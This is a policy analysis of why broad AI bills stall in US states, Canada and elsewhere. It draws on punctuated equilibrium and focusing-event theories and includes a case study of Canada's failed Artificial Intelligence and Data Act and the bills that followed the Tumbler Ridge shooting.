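# Why comprehensive AI bills stall, and what that implies for the timing of AI safety legislation

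## What a comprehensive AI bill is and the ways it can fail

A comprehensive AI bill sets general duties for artificial intelligence across many sectors and uses at once, much as a data protection law covers banks, hospitals and shops. The European Union, Canada, South Korea, Brazil and a number of US states have all worked on one since about 2021. Few of these bills have come into force as planned. More often the bill lapsed, a governor vetoed it, or the legislature that passed it later postponed or rewrote it. Meanwhile, US states have passed hundreds of narrower AI laws. In the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) described state lawmakers backing away from wide-ranging bills that governors thought too onerous for the industry and returning with more targeted ones.

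### Three kinds of AI law

Most comprehensive bills place heavy duties only on "high-risk" or "high-impact" systems, meaning AI used in important decisions such as hiring, lending, housing or health care. One practical reason to build a law around uses is that AI is hard to define and the definition keeps changing. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, pointed out that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had to revise its official definition in November 2023. A job application is a more stable subject for a law. The American model for this approach is the AI Act that Colorado passed in 2024. Its core was risk management programs, impact assessments and a duty of care, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by the startup advocacy group Engine.

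A frontier AI law applies only to developers of the most capable general-purpose models and addresses only severe harms. California's 2025 law, SB 53, deals with catastrophes that could kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies the common elements of these laws as transparency, safety frameworks (a developer's written plan for managing the worst risks) and incident reporting.

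The remaining kind of law deals with a single harm. Deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) are the usual example. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours. Rules for one use of AI, such as companion chatbots or insurers' coverage decisions, are similar enough to belong in the same group.

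To see the differences, suppose a small software firm sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The firm built the tool on a large language model that it rents from a major AI developer, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to hire cashiers.

Under a broad bill on Colorado's original pattern, the software firm and the supermarket would have most of the duties. The firm would have to take care to prevent discrimination in its rankings and tell its customers what the tool can and cannot do. The supermarket would need a risk management program and an impact assessment, and would have to tell applicants that software is helping to judge them. The bill that New York's Senate passed in 2026 would also require independent audits of high-risk systems. Buying the tool from a supplier would not relieve the supermarket of responsibility. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's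 *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) advises clients that a business that uses a third-party AI tool in hiring is a "deployer" under most state frameworks and is itself responsible for compliance. The company that made the underlying model would usually have few duties, unless it offered the model for decisions of this sort.

A frontier law reverses this. The model's developer would have to publish a safety framework, assess the risk of catastrophe and report critical safety incidents to a regulator. In Illinois it would also have to pay for outside audits from 2028. The software firm and the supermarket would have no duties under the law, and it would not help an applicant whom the tool had ranked unfairly.

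A deepfake law would normally not affect any of the three companies. It would apply only if someone misused the technology, for instance if a recruiter turned an applicant's video interview into a fake sexual image. The recruiter would be liable, and any platform hosting the image would have 48 hours to remove it.

The broad bill would also apply to a bank scoring loans, a landlord screening tenants and a hospital triaging patients, so many organisations have a reason to ask for changes. A frontier law directly affects a handful of companies, and some of them may not object. Engine reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar efforts.

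Some bills don't fit neatly into one of these groups. Texas lawmakers introduced a broad bill in 2025, but the final version applied many of the original private-sector mandates only to public bodies, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Observers also disagree about whether comprehensive laws are expanding or retreating. Epstein Becker Green wrote that "omnibus" AI statutes kept expanding in 2026, while Engine called the widespread retreat from the comprehensive model the biggest story of the session. Both considered Colorado, where a new law based on notice and disclosure replaced the 2024 act. They differ mostly over what to call a law like this, which still applies across sectors but requires much less of the companies it covers.

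### From draft to enforcement

In a parliamentary system such as Canada's or Britain's, a minister introduces most of the bills that matter. Members debate the principle at second reading, a committee hears witnesses and amends the text clause by clause, the chamber votes again, and the bill goes through the same stages in the second chamber before it receives royal assent. A government with a majority rarely loses one of these votes, but it does run short of time. Ministers decide which bills get scarce hours on the floor, and a contested AI bill can wait behind others for years. Some governments announce a bill and never introduce it. A bill can also fail because the session ends early through prorogation, the formal closing of a session by the Crown or its representative on the prime minister's advice. In Canada, prorogation ends unfinished government bills unless the House of Commons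 agrees to revive them in the next session. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act ended this way in January 2025.

A US legislature has more points where one person can block a bill. A new bill goes to a committee, whose chair can often decline to schedule a hearing, and many bills stop there without a recorded vote. A bill that clears committee needs a majority on the floor and must then pass the second chamber in identical form (every state except Nebraska has two chambers). The broad bill that New York's Senate passed in 2026 still needed the Assembly's approval when it reached that chamber in June. The governor, or the president for a bill in Congress, can then veto the bill, and legislatures seldom have the votes to override. Unlike prime ministers, governors do not depend on the legislature for their jobs, and they sometimes veto bills from their own party, as California's did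 with a frontier safety bill in 2024.

Legislative calendars stop many of the rest. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, 44 states entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026, and 23 of them let unfinished bills carry over from 2025. In the other 21, the old bills were dead and sponsors had to start again. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Niparko (2026), in *AI Regulation in 2026*, a blog review of the year, explained that New Mexico meets every year, but its even-year sessions last no more than 30 days and cover little beyond the budget, bills the governor has vetoed and subjects the governor has put on the list. A bill against sensitive deepfakes was among those that failed there in 2026, so narrow bills can run out of time too. In Colorado, lawmakers proposed an amendment to the state's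 AI Act in the last days of the 2025 session, but the session ended before anyone voted on it, according to *US state AI legislation* (2025) from IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists.

A comprehensive AI bill can still fail after it is signed. Legislators can move the start date, a court can suspend enforcement, and a later session can repeal it. All three happened to Colorado's 2024 act within about two years. The legislature delayed it to 30 June 2026, a court order paused enforcement, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a bill that repealed and replaced it before it had taken effect.

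### What counts as a stall

In this report, a stall is any outcome short of a broad law taking effect on schedule. A bill stalls if a government promises it but never introduces it, if it sits in committee or in the second chamber, if it lapses at the end of a session, or if a governor vetoes it. A law also counts as stalled if a legislature postpones it or repeals and replaces it.

Postponement counts as a failure here, even though the law has passed, because the supermarket owes its applicants nothing under the law until the start date. A tracker will still list the law as enacted. Delay also gives opponents another session to reopen the text, which is how Colorado went from postponement to repeal. And AI rules go out of date quickly, so a broad law that starts two years late may have been written for the wrong products. China issued rules on synthetic media on 25 November 2022, five days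 before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neuillé recounts that the regulator had a new set, written around generative AI, in effect by the following August.

Nearly every serious law has a lead time, because regulators need time to write standards and companies need time to comply. A delay therefore counts as a stall only when it departs from the law's original schedule. For example, a later vote to add a third year to a two-year lead time is a stall, but the original two years are not. This definition still groups a six-month delay with a veto, so the severity of each case has to be judged separately. Calling a bill stalled also doesn't imply that it deserved to pass, and some of the governors and legislators who stopped these bills had good arguments.

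### How many bills pass

State lawmakers introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023. The yearly totals since then are far higher.

| Year | Source of the count | AI bills introduced in US states | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | MultiState | 635 | 99 | 16% |
| 2025 | MultiState | 1,208 | 145 | 12% |
| 2026, to late November | National Conference of State Legislatures, as given by Niparko | 1,539 | 280 | 18% |

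The growth in introductions is real. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) had already listed 1,561 bills in 45 states by March. The apparent jump in the share enacted is much less certain, because the last row comes from a different tracker. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) uses a New York University count and reports 109 new state AI laws by 1 July 2026, slightly fewer than the 121 a year earlier. That count rose by only 38 in the second half of 2025, to 159. A similar rise in the second half of 2026 would bring the total to roughly 150, far below 280, so the National Conference of State Legislatures is almost certainly using a wider definition.

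These figures depend heavily on what counts as an AI bill. MultiState includes bills on study committees, budget items and driverless cars. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only bills likely to create direct obligations for private companies, and found 210 in 2025, of which 20 had passed.

Congress has produced much less. MultiState counted 107 AI bills there in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of its yearly AI Index, described the number passed as low. Congress has nonetheless shown interest in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) recorded 102 AI-related witnesses at congressional hearings in 2025, up from 5 in 2017. The main AI statute from 2025 was the Take It Down Act. By June 2026, a broad federal framework had reached the discussion draft stage.

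A passage rate of 12% is ordinary and doesn't prove that AI bills face special difficulty. MultiState notes that on average less than 15% of all bills in state legislatures become law, and in Congress the usual share is a few per cent. Legislators introduce bills to stake out a position, to please a constituency or to start a conversation that will take several sessions, and the same proposal often appears under two numbers because each chamber has its own copy. The passage rate is therefore a poor measure of legislative success. Chatbot laws were the great success of 2026, yet on Babwah Brennen's count the states enacted 14 out of more than 100 bills, or at most 14%, about the same as for AI bills in general.

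The content of the successful bills is better evidence. Of the 144 state AI laws MultiState then had on record for 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 27 contained no mandates, and 22 placed duties only on public bodies. The other 28 placed specific mandates on private developers or deployers, and most of them were narrow. In 2026 Babwah Brennen saw a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, in a half-year when both Republican and Democratic states were passing AI rules for insurers and chatbots. So the same legislatures, in the same sessions, were willing to regulate AI but mostly unwilling to do it through one general law. The number of broad bills is small, and a few governors with strong views could explain much of the American pattern, so other countries are worth examining too.

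This raises two questions. Why do broad AI bills stall in places that pass narrow ones every year, and can AI safety laws, which aim to prevent severe harm, pass only after an alarming event? California, New York and Illinois have all legislated against catastrophes larger than any AI has yet caused, though many people who work on AI risk assume that an alarming event has to come first, and older safety laws give them some support. Political scientists have studied for decades why policy stands still for years and then changes quickly, and their theories bear on both questions.

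## How political science explains long stillness and sudden change

Much of this research builds on punctuated equilibrium theory, which the American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in the early 1990s. They took the name from biology, where it describes species that barely change for long periods and then change quickly. Older theories of policymaking tended to explain either the quiet years or the upheavals, but Baumgartner and Jones wanted one explanation for both, since the same institutions produce both. Congress mostly adjusts programmes a little each year, but Baumgartner and Jones remark in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* that it did not create Medicare in 1965 by small steps.

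### How a settled policy comes apart

The theory starts from limited attention. A person can think hard about only one or two things at a time, and a president or a full legislature is similarly limited. Governments cope by leaving most issues to small groups of specialists, such as committee members, agency officials and trade associations. These groups work on thousands of issues at the same time, with little publicity, and adjust each policy slightly from year to year.

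Sometimes a single interest dominates such a group. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call this a policy monopoly. It depends on an institution with authority over the issue and on a simple, favourable image of the policy. American civilian nuclear power once had both. People associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, so outsiders had little reason to interfere. While such an image lasts, pressure for change tends to fade before it has much effect. Theorists call this negative feedback and usually compare it to a thermostat.

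The monopoly weakens when the image changes. Opponents of nuclear power drew attention to danger and environmental damage, which brought in people who had opinions about safety but none about reactor engineering. Newcomers also take the issue to new venues, so a group that keeps losing in a committee that favors the monopoly can try a court, a state legislature or a rival committee. Each new venue generates more news, which gives more officials a reason to get involved. While this positive feedback lasts, a fairly small event can have large effects on policy.

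Federal crime policy changed suddenly in the late 1960s. The federal government had previously played a modest part in fighting crime. Then press coverage of crime, the share of Americans naming it as the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it all rose together, while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. After that, the measures of attention stopped moving together. Baumgartner and colleagues (2006) don't claim to know which of them started the change, because each reinforced the others.

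Attention moves on, but the new agencies and rules usually stay, and a new set of insiders forms around them. A short burst of attention can therefore shape policy for a long time, though not always in favour of the people who wanted the fight. In Europe, immigrant-rights groups won in national courts, but their opponents then took the issue to the European Union and weakened those victories.

### The evidence from budgets

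Budgets are useful for testing the theory because they provide long series of numbers. If governments adjusted smoothly to many independent changes in the world, yearly changes in spending should roughly follow a bell-shaped normal curve. Researchers instead find more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones, and far more huge ones than in a normal curve. Yearly changes in 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003 have this pattern.

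The statistic for this pattern is kurtosis. It is the average of each change's distance from the mean raised to the fourth power, divided by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives extreme changes much more weight. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a government has 100 budget lines, and half rise by 1% while half fall by 1%, the kurtosis is 1. If 96 do not move, two rise by 5% and two fall by 5%, the variance is the same but the kurtosis is 25.

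Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, calculated the kurtosis of changes in a range of American data. Kurtosis is high when most changes are small and a few are very large. It averaged about 6 for elections, newspaper coverage and the stock market, 23 for hearings, statutes and other parts of the policy process, and 72 for budgets. They attribute the rise to institutional friction. Holding a hearing takes far less agreement than passing a law, and the more agreement a decision requires, the more its results should come in jumps.

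Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, studied national budgets in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Denmark and Belgium, along with American state and Danish local spending. They found a power law in all of them, meaning that the number of changes above a given size falls off slowly enough for giant ones to be fairly common. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), two of whom worked on the earlier study, caution in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that the standard graphs for spotting power laws can mislead. This casts doubt on the claim that budget changes follow a power law, but the excess of tiny and huge changes does not depend on that claim.

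The claim that punctuation grows at later stages of lawmaking has weaker support. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) tested it on 32 series from three countries. It mainly used L-kurtosis, a version of kurtosis that single outliers distort less. A normal curve has an L-kurtosis of about 0.12.

| Country | Elections | Bills or laws | Budgets |
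|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.22 to 0.30 | 0.25 (statutes) | 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Denmark | 0.25 | 0.26 (bills and government reports) | 0.43 to 0.49 |
| Belgium | 0.14 | 0.29 (laws) | 0.64 |

Budgets stand out in every country, but laws mostly don't. American statutes score 0.33, the same as presidential elections and lower than House hearings. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen found statutes to be the most punctuated series outside budgets when they fitted curves to the data directly, so the ranking depends on the method. The American statute series also counts how many laws Congress passed on each topic, not how much each law changed, so a deepfake law and a general AI act would count as one law each. The evidence for friction is therefore strong for budgets and weaker for statutes, and it bears only indirectly on why broad bills do worse than narrow ones.

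The similarity between countries may matter more for AI. Denmark has a single-chamber parliament and strong parties, yet its figures look much like the American ones. That is a reason to doubt any explanation of stalled AI bills that rests mainly on the American separation of powers.

### A friction model with numbers

The history of Social Security, the American public pension, illustrates the friction argument. Congress set the programme's basic structure in 1939. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman pressed for expansion, advisory commissions backed it, and members introduced 54 bills on the subject in 1941 alone, but only two very minor changes passed before 1950. Then one law raised benefits by 77%, and spending grew by 25% in one fiscal year and 37% in the next. Jones and colleagues attribute both the long wait and the size of the eventual reform to the difficulty of getting agreement, and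 their account does not involve a disaster.

One model of government response is R = βS − C, where S is the signal that reaches government, β is the benefit of acting on it, C is the cost of agreement and R is the response. Government does nothing until βS exceeds C.

The effect is easy to calculate in a simplified model. Each year, the pressure on a policy is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, with positive values for pressure to regulate more and negative values for pressure to regulate less. Government ignores pressure below a certain threshold in either direction and responds in full to anything above it.

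With a threshold of 1, government acts in about 32% of years, and the average change is about 1.5 units. Doubling the threshold to 2 makes action seven times rarer, at about 4.6% of years, and raises the average change to about 2.4 units. The kurtosis of the yearly changes is 3 with no threshold, about 4.5 with a threshold of 1, and about 24 with a threshold of 2. The pressure has no fat tails here, so the threshold alone produces the fat tails in the yearly changes.

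Half of those years of action are years of deregulation, so a new restriction would come roughly once every 44 years at the higher threshold and once every six at the lower. Broad AI bills have been around for about five years, and the chance of no new restriction in that time is 89% at the higher threshold and 42% at the lower. A five-year stall in one country is therefore very weak evidence about how much friction that country has.

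The toy model leaves out a great deal, including memory. Real grievances pile up, and if unanswered pressure carries over from year to year, a threshold of 2 produces action about once in seven years instead of once in 22. Real thresholds also move. According to Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), a war or an economic crisis can make it harder to get anything else onto the agenda, while existing attention to a related problem can make it easier. Journalists and politicians also take up a subject because others have, which produces jumps even where acting is easy. *Why are policy agendas punctuated* (Walgrave and Vliegenthart) found in Belgian data that friction and this kind of cascade each contributed independently.

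For AI bills, the model's biggest omission is probably the choice of what to pass. In the model, government either does nothing or responds in full, but a real legislature can also pass a smaller law that fewer people oppose. It also needs a draft of whatever it passes.

### Problems, proposals and politics

The supply of drafts is central to John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should fix, perhaps because a statistic worsens or a bridge falls down. In the policy stream, specialists write, criticise and rewrite proposals, often for years. The proposals that last tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists.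 The political stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, the public mood and the demands of organised groups.

A policy window opens when, at the same time, people recognise a problem, a proposal is ready, and politicians have a reason to act. Some windows are predictable, such as when a law is about to expire or a new government takes office. Others follow accidents. Windows usually close quickly, because attention shifts, officials feel they have done something, or their attempts have failed.

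The streams rarely join by themselves. Kingdon used the term policy entrepreneur for a person who invests time, reputation or money in a proposal and waits for a problem to attach it to. They can be legislators, officials, lobbyists or academics, and they often attach the same proposal to different problems over time. Advocates of federal money for mass transit, for example, presented it first as a remedy for traffic congestion, then for pollution and then for the energy shortage.

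It's less clear how often elections open windows. Peter John and Will Jennings studied the 27 largest shifts in the priorities that British governments announced in the Queen's speech, the yearly statement of their plans. Only six came in the first year of a new government, although a new government is one of the more obvious openings in Kingdon's account.

### Focusing events and fading attention

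Kingdon also noticed that crises moved transport policy more than health policy. A plane crash kills many people at once, while most illness harms people at different times and places. Thomas Birkland later made disasters like plane crashes a separate topic of study.

Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm, or reveal that greater harm is possible, and the harm must fall on an identifiable place or group. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at practically the same time. This last condition matters because insiders who hear of a problem first, as they usually do, have time to settle on a reassuring explanation before the public learns of it.

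Birkland calls these potential focusing events, since many of them change nothing. The route from event to law has several steps, and it can break at any of them:

1. The event gets heavy news coverage and reveals, or seems to reveal, a failure of policy.
2. Groups that already wanted change gain supporters and present the event as proof. Groups that prefer existing policy try to contain it, for instance by blaming one careless company.
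3. The issue rises on the official agenda, and committees hold hearings.
4. A policy window opens, and a law passes if a suitable proposal is available and enough politicians want it.

Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found support for the middle steps in natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most of these events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field, and they could also lead interest groups to mobilise. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* cautions that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields, and Birkland's comparison of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* supports this. Focusing events can also change the agenda in parliamentary systems. In Belgium in the 1990s, police failures in the case of the child murderer Marc Dutroux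 forced an issue onto an agenda that party leaders normally controlled.

In AI safety, the usual term is a "warning shot." Mengesha (2026) reports in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that many researchers expect that stricter and more costly rules will not become politically feasible without harmful incidents or near misses. Birkland's definition excludes much of what people call a warning shot. A worrying test result that a company discusses with officials for months before publishing it would not qualify, because the public learns of it much later than officials do. A hiring tool that slowly turns away thousands of qualified applicants would not qualify either, because each applicant loses one job opportunity and probably never finds out why. Broad AI bills mostly address slow, scattered harms like these lost jobs.

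Attention also fades, often before the problem has gone away. The economist Anthony Downs called this pattern the issue-attention cycle in a 1972 essay on environmental politics. At first, only experts and interest groups care about a problem. Then some event alarms the public, and people are confident that the country can solve the problem. Next they realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. They lose interest, partly from discouragement and partly from boredom, while a newer problem starts to alarm the public. After that, the old problem gets only occasional bursts of attention, though the agencies set up during the excitement keep working.

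This is a problem for laws with long lead times, because a legislature may pass a law while the public is alarmed, but the duties may start only after most people have lost interest. The companies that have to comply are still following the law, and by then they know what it will cost them.

### What each theory implies for a broad AI bill

These accounts overlap a good deal, but they don't make the same predictions, and different evidence would count against each.

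| Theory | Prediction for a broad AI bill | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuated equilibrium | The bill makes little progress while most politicians see AI mainly as an economic opportunity and leave it to sympathetic insiders. It moves once the image and the venue change. | A broad law passes while the old image and the old insiders are still in place, or the public image of AI turns dark for years and policy barely moves. |
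| Institutional friction | More required approvals mean a longer wait and a bigger law at the end of it. | Systems with few veto points stall just as often, or broad rules build up through small yearly steps. |
| Kingdon's streams | The bill passes when a recognised problem, a finished proposal and political will coincide. | Legislatures pass broad laws with one of these plainly missing, or repeatedly fail to when all are present. |
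| Focusing events | Hearings and bills multiply after a sudden public harm, and the resulting rules deal with that harm. | A serious event has no effect on the agenda, or events make no difference to which laws pass. |
| Issue-attention cycle | Support falls as the costs become clear. Late bills die, and legislators delay or weaken laws they have already passed. | Attention stays high for years, or costly duties survive intact after it fades. |

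California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws without a disaster first, so the strongest version of the focusing-event view, that no AI safety law can pass before a disaster, is wrong. Birkland never held that version. The claim Mengesha reports is about strict and costly rules, and the state laws don't refute it because they mainly require transparency.

Punctuated equilibrium is hard to apply to AI for a more basic reason. Baumgartner and Jones developed it for fields such as nuclear power, which had established policies and insiders. When the first broad AI bills appeared around 2021, there was hardly any general AI policy for insiders to defend. The lack of a law may be due more to the subject being new than to a strong policy monopoly. Applying the theory requires showing which committee, agency or group of companies controlled the issue and how it kept others out.

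Several of the theories suggest that narrow bills will do better, but for different reasons. On the friction account, a broad bill gives more groups a reason to object, so the threshold for passing it is higher. (George Tsebelis's theory of veto players is related, and is based on the number of actors who must agree to a change.) On the focusing-event account, an event draws attention to one kind of harm, and the natural remedy is a law against that harm.

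The difference matters a lot after an alarming incident. If friction is the main obstacle, a big enough shock could get a broad bill passed, and the law might be a large one. But if legislators mainly respond to the particular harm in front of them, the same shock would produce one more narrow law and leave the broad bill no closer to passing.

### Can these theories predict anything?

The standard criticism of these theories is that they explain events much better afterwards than beforehand. Once a law has passed, it is easy to find a window that opened or an image that changed, and if the law failed, one can say the window was too small. In the Social Security case, Jones and colleagues write that a window of opportunity existed in the 1940s, although Congress did almost nothing for a decade. If a window can stay open that long without a law passing, the term explains very little.

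Baumgartner and colleagues (2006) accept much of this. They write that nobody can foresee when the next punctuation in a given field will come or what it will produce. But they argue that the theory can predict the pattern of change across the whole system, with many tiny changes, few moderate ones and some enormous ones, much as geologists can describe the pattern of earthquakes without knowing when the next one will come. They also admit that the theory has become vaguer as researchers have applied it to more subjects.

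This is a good reply for budgets. Normal curves would have refuted the theory, and none of the 32 series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium was normal. But the test isn't very demanding. Daily returns on the American stock market aren't normal either, with a kurtosis of about 7.6, so fat tails don't by themselves show anything peculiar to government.

These theories are less useful to a legislator or campaigner who wants to know whether a particular AI bill will pass this session. At most, they can help estimate whether its odds have changed, and only if the measures are chosen in advance. Before knowing how any bill turns out, a researcher could track press coverage, polls and hearings on AI, and record when new committees or agencies claim authority over it. If large laws were no more common after those measures rose together than at other times, that would be evidence against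 the theories.

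## Canada: the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and what followed it

Canada's government wrote one of the earliest comprehensive AI bills, failed to pass it in more than two and a half years, and has since gone back to Parliament with narrower bills on some of the same problems. The industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced the original bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27. The other two parts created a new consumer privacy law for businesses and a tribunal to go with it, as the law firm Gowling WLG explains in *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*.

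### What AIDA would have required

AIDA applied to anyone who designed, developed or supplied an AI system in interprovincial or international trade, or who managed one in operation. They had to work out whether the system was "high-impact". If it was, they had to identify the risks of harm and biased output, reduce those risks, check that the measures worked, keep records and publish a plain-language description of the system. They also had to notify the minister if the system caused material harm or was likely to. Harm meant injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual, so fake videos that swung an election would not obviously have counted.

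The bill left the cabinet to define "high-impact" by regulation after Parliament had voted. In 2022, the software firm and the supermarket in the earlier hiring example could not have told from the bill whether its main duties applied to their ranking tool. In March 2023 the government published a companion paper that named hiring tools as a likely candidate for the high-impact category. The government expected the regulations to take about two years, with nothing in force before 2025.

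The industry minister would have enforced the Act, with help from an AI and Data Commissioner whom the minister could choose from the department's senior officials. The minister could demand records, order an audit and, where a system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, order a company to stop using it. A company that broke the main duties could be fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. For the worst offences, such as knowingly releasing a system that was likely to cause serious injury and then did, the maximum fine was C$25 million or 5%, and individuals could go to prison.

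### Thirty-one months in Parliament

The House of Commons took ten months to approve C-27 in principle, and its industry committee started hearings five months after that. Champagne opened the hearings on 26 September 2023 by promising amendments to AIDA, but the committee did not receive the full text of the amendments until 28 November. During those two months, witnesses gave evidence on a bill that the minister had said he would change.

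The amendments wrote seven classes of high-impact system into the Act itself, covering employment, access to services, biometric identification, online content moderation, health care, courts and policing. They also separated the duties of developers from those of businesses that only use a system, and added duties for general-purpose systems like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months after Champagne introduced the bill. The amendments dealt with the most obvious objection to AIDA, but only about 17 months after the bill was introduced. Criticism continued, according to *What's Next After AIDA?* by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a technology and society centre at the University of Toronto.

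In spring 2024 the committee began voting on C-27 clause by clause, starting with the privacy parts, and members got stuck on the proposed tribunal. They had not reached AIDA by 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister. On his advice, the Governor General prorogued Parliament the same day, which ended C-27.

### Why it took so long

Prorogation explains when the bill died, but not why it was still in committee after 31 months. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, argue that a series of missed opportunities delayed AIDA for so long that it died. They note how much of the bill the government explicitly tied to economic development. They object that the same department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), was meant to both promote and regulate the AI industry, and they criticise the consultation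 and the lack of protection for workers. Their critical analysis of AIDA, its origins and its stated purposes is a good way to find the bill's faults, but studying one bill can't show which faults caused the delay, because other bills with the same faults may have passed.

Critics of the consultation usually say that ISED held more than 300 meetings on the bill, only nine of them with civil society groups. That count deserves some caution because it circulates mainly among the bill's critics and depends on how one classifies universities, unions and professional bodies. The timing of the meetings probably matters more than the ratio. ISED held no general public consultation on AIDA before Champagne introduced it, and the meetings came afterwards. Parliament then spent time on disputes that a consultation draft might have brought out earlier, including the one over what "high-impact" meant.

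Bundling AI with privacy also delayed AIDA while the committee argued about a privacy tribunal. But bundling isn't the whole explanation, because an earlier privacy bill, C-11 of 2020, had no AI act attached and also died, when the government called an election in 2021, as Legal 500 recounts in *Canada tables Bill C-36*. Privacy reform was apparently slow on its own, and AIDA could move no faster than the privacy bill it was attached to.

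The largest technology companies told the committee that AIDA's scope was too wide, and business groups worried about moving ahead of other countries. Many civil society groups wanted the government to withdraw the bill because it was too weak, while some prominent AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, wanted Parliament to pass it quickly. The critics' conflicting complaints don't show that industry had the power to stop the bill.

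The same government passed two other contested technology laws in 2023, the Online Streaming Act and the Online News Act, each in under 15 months. Google and Meta fought the Online News Act hard, and Meta responded by blocking news on its platforms in Canada. The Liberals also had no majority in that Parliament, so neither minority government nor opposition from large technology companies was enough to kill a bill. AIDA most likely failed because the draft was unfinished, it was bundled with slow-moving privacy legislation, and the government gave it only modest priority. The regulator's place within government and the thin consultation made the bill easier to attack, but there is less reason to think they were decisive.

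Ontario's Bill 194, which regulates the use of AI by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and the police, was introduced in May 2024 and received royal assent that November. The Schwartz Reisman Institute presents this as an example of how provinces can move faster than Ottawa. But Ontario's government also had a majority, and the bill regulated bodies that the government mostly funds.

### The chances without prorogation

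C-27 would probably have died anyway. It still needed to finish in committee and pass both the House and the Senate, and a dispute over government documents about a green technology fund had blocked nearly all other business in the House since late September 2024. The New Democrats, who had kept the Liberals in office, promised in December to vote them out at the next opportunity, and the House was due back on 27 January.

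On generous guesses, the government had a one-in-four chance of surviving until the summer of 2025, and the committee and the later stages each had an even chance of finishing in time. Together, these give C-27 about a 6% chance of passing. The guess about the government's survival matters most. Even if the bill had passed by that summer, regulations would have taken another two years, so AIDA's main duties would have taken effect in the second half of 2027.

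Changing the bill earlier would have helped much more than a few extra months at the end. If Champagne had introduced AIDA as a separate bill, with the seven classes already in it, the committee could have voted on it in 2023 or early 2024, while the agreement with the New Democrats still held. AIDA would then have had a reasonable chance of passing, though it would still have competed for time with every other bill.

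### Tumbler Ridge and the bills of June 2026

After Mark Carney won the April 2025 election, he appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. Solomon soon said he wanted to put more weight on the economic benefits of AI and less on warnings and regulation, and he did not bring AIDA back.

On 10 February 2026 an attacker carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northeastern British Columbia. It was one of the deadliest school shootings in Canadian history. It then emerged that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier and had considered alerting the police at the time, but had not done so. The shooting meets every part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Its connection with AI was less direct than that of a plane crash caused by an autopilot, because the revelation was that OpenAI had noticed a warning sign and not reported it.

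Four months later the government published its AI strategy, "AI for All", after a consultation that drew more than 11,000 submissions and was far larger than any held on AIDA. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, ISED reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity and warns that AI will make consequential decisions in hiring, lending, health care and public services. AIDA's amended text covered much the same uses, but the strategy proposed no successor to it. The government plans to protect Canadians through modern privacy and online safety laws, stronger national AI safety capabilities and secure government systems. It wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, and treats public trust mainly as a condition for reaching that target.

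The online safety bill came first. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, reached the House on 10 June, 120 days after the shooting. It would block children under 16 from having social media accounts, as The Canadian Press reported in *Ottawa moves to ban kids under 16 from social media* (2026). It would also require AI chatbot companies to act "responsibly", lower the risk of harmful content, and have crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), also from The Canadian Press. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effect would depend on the details.

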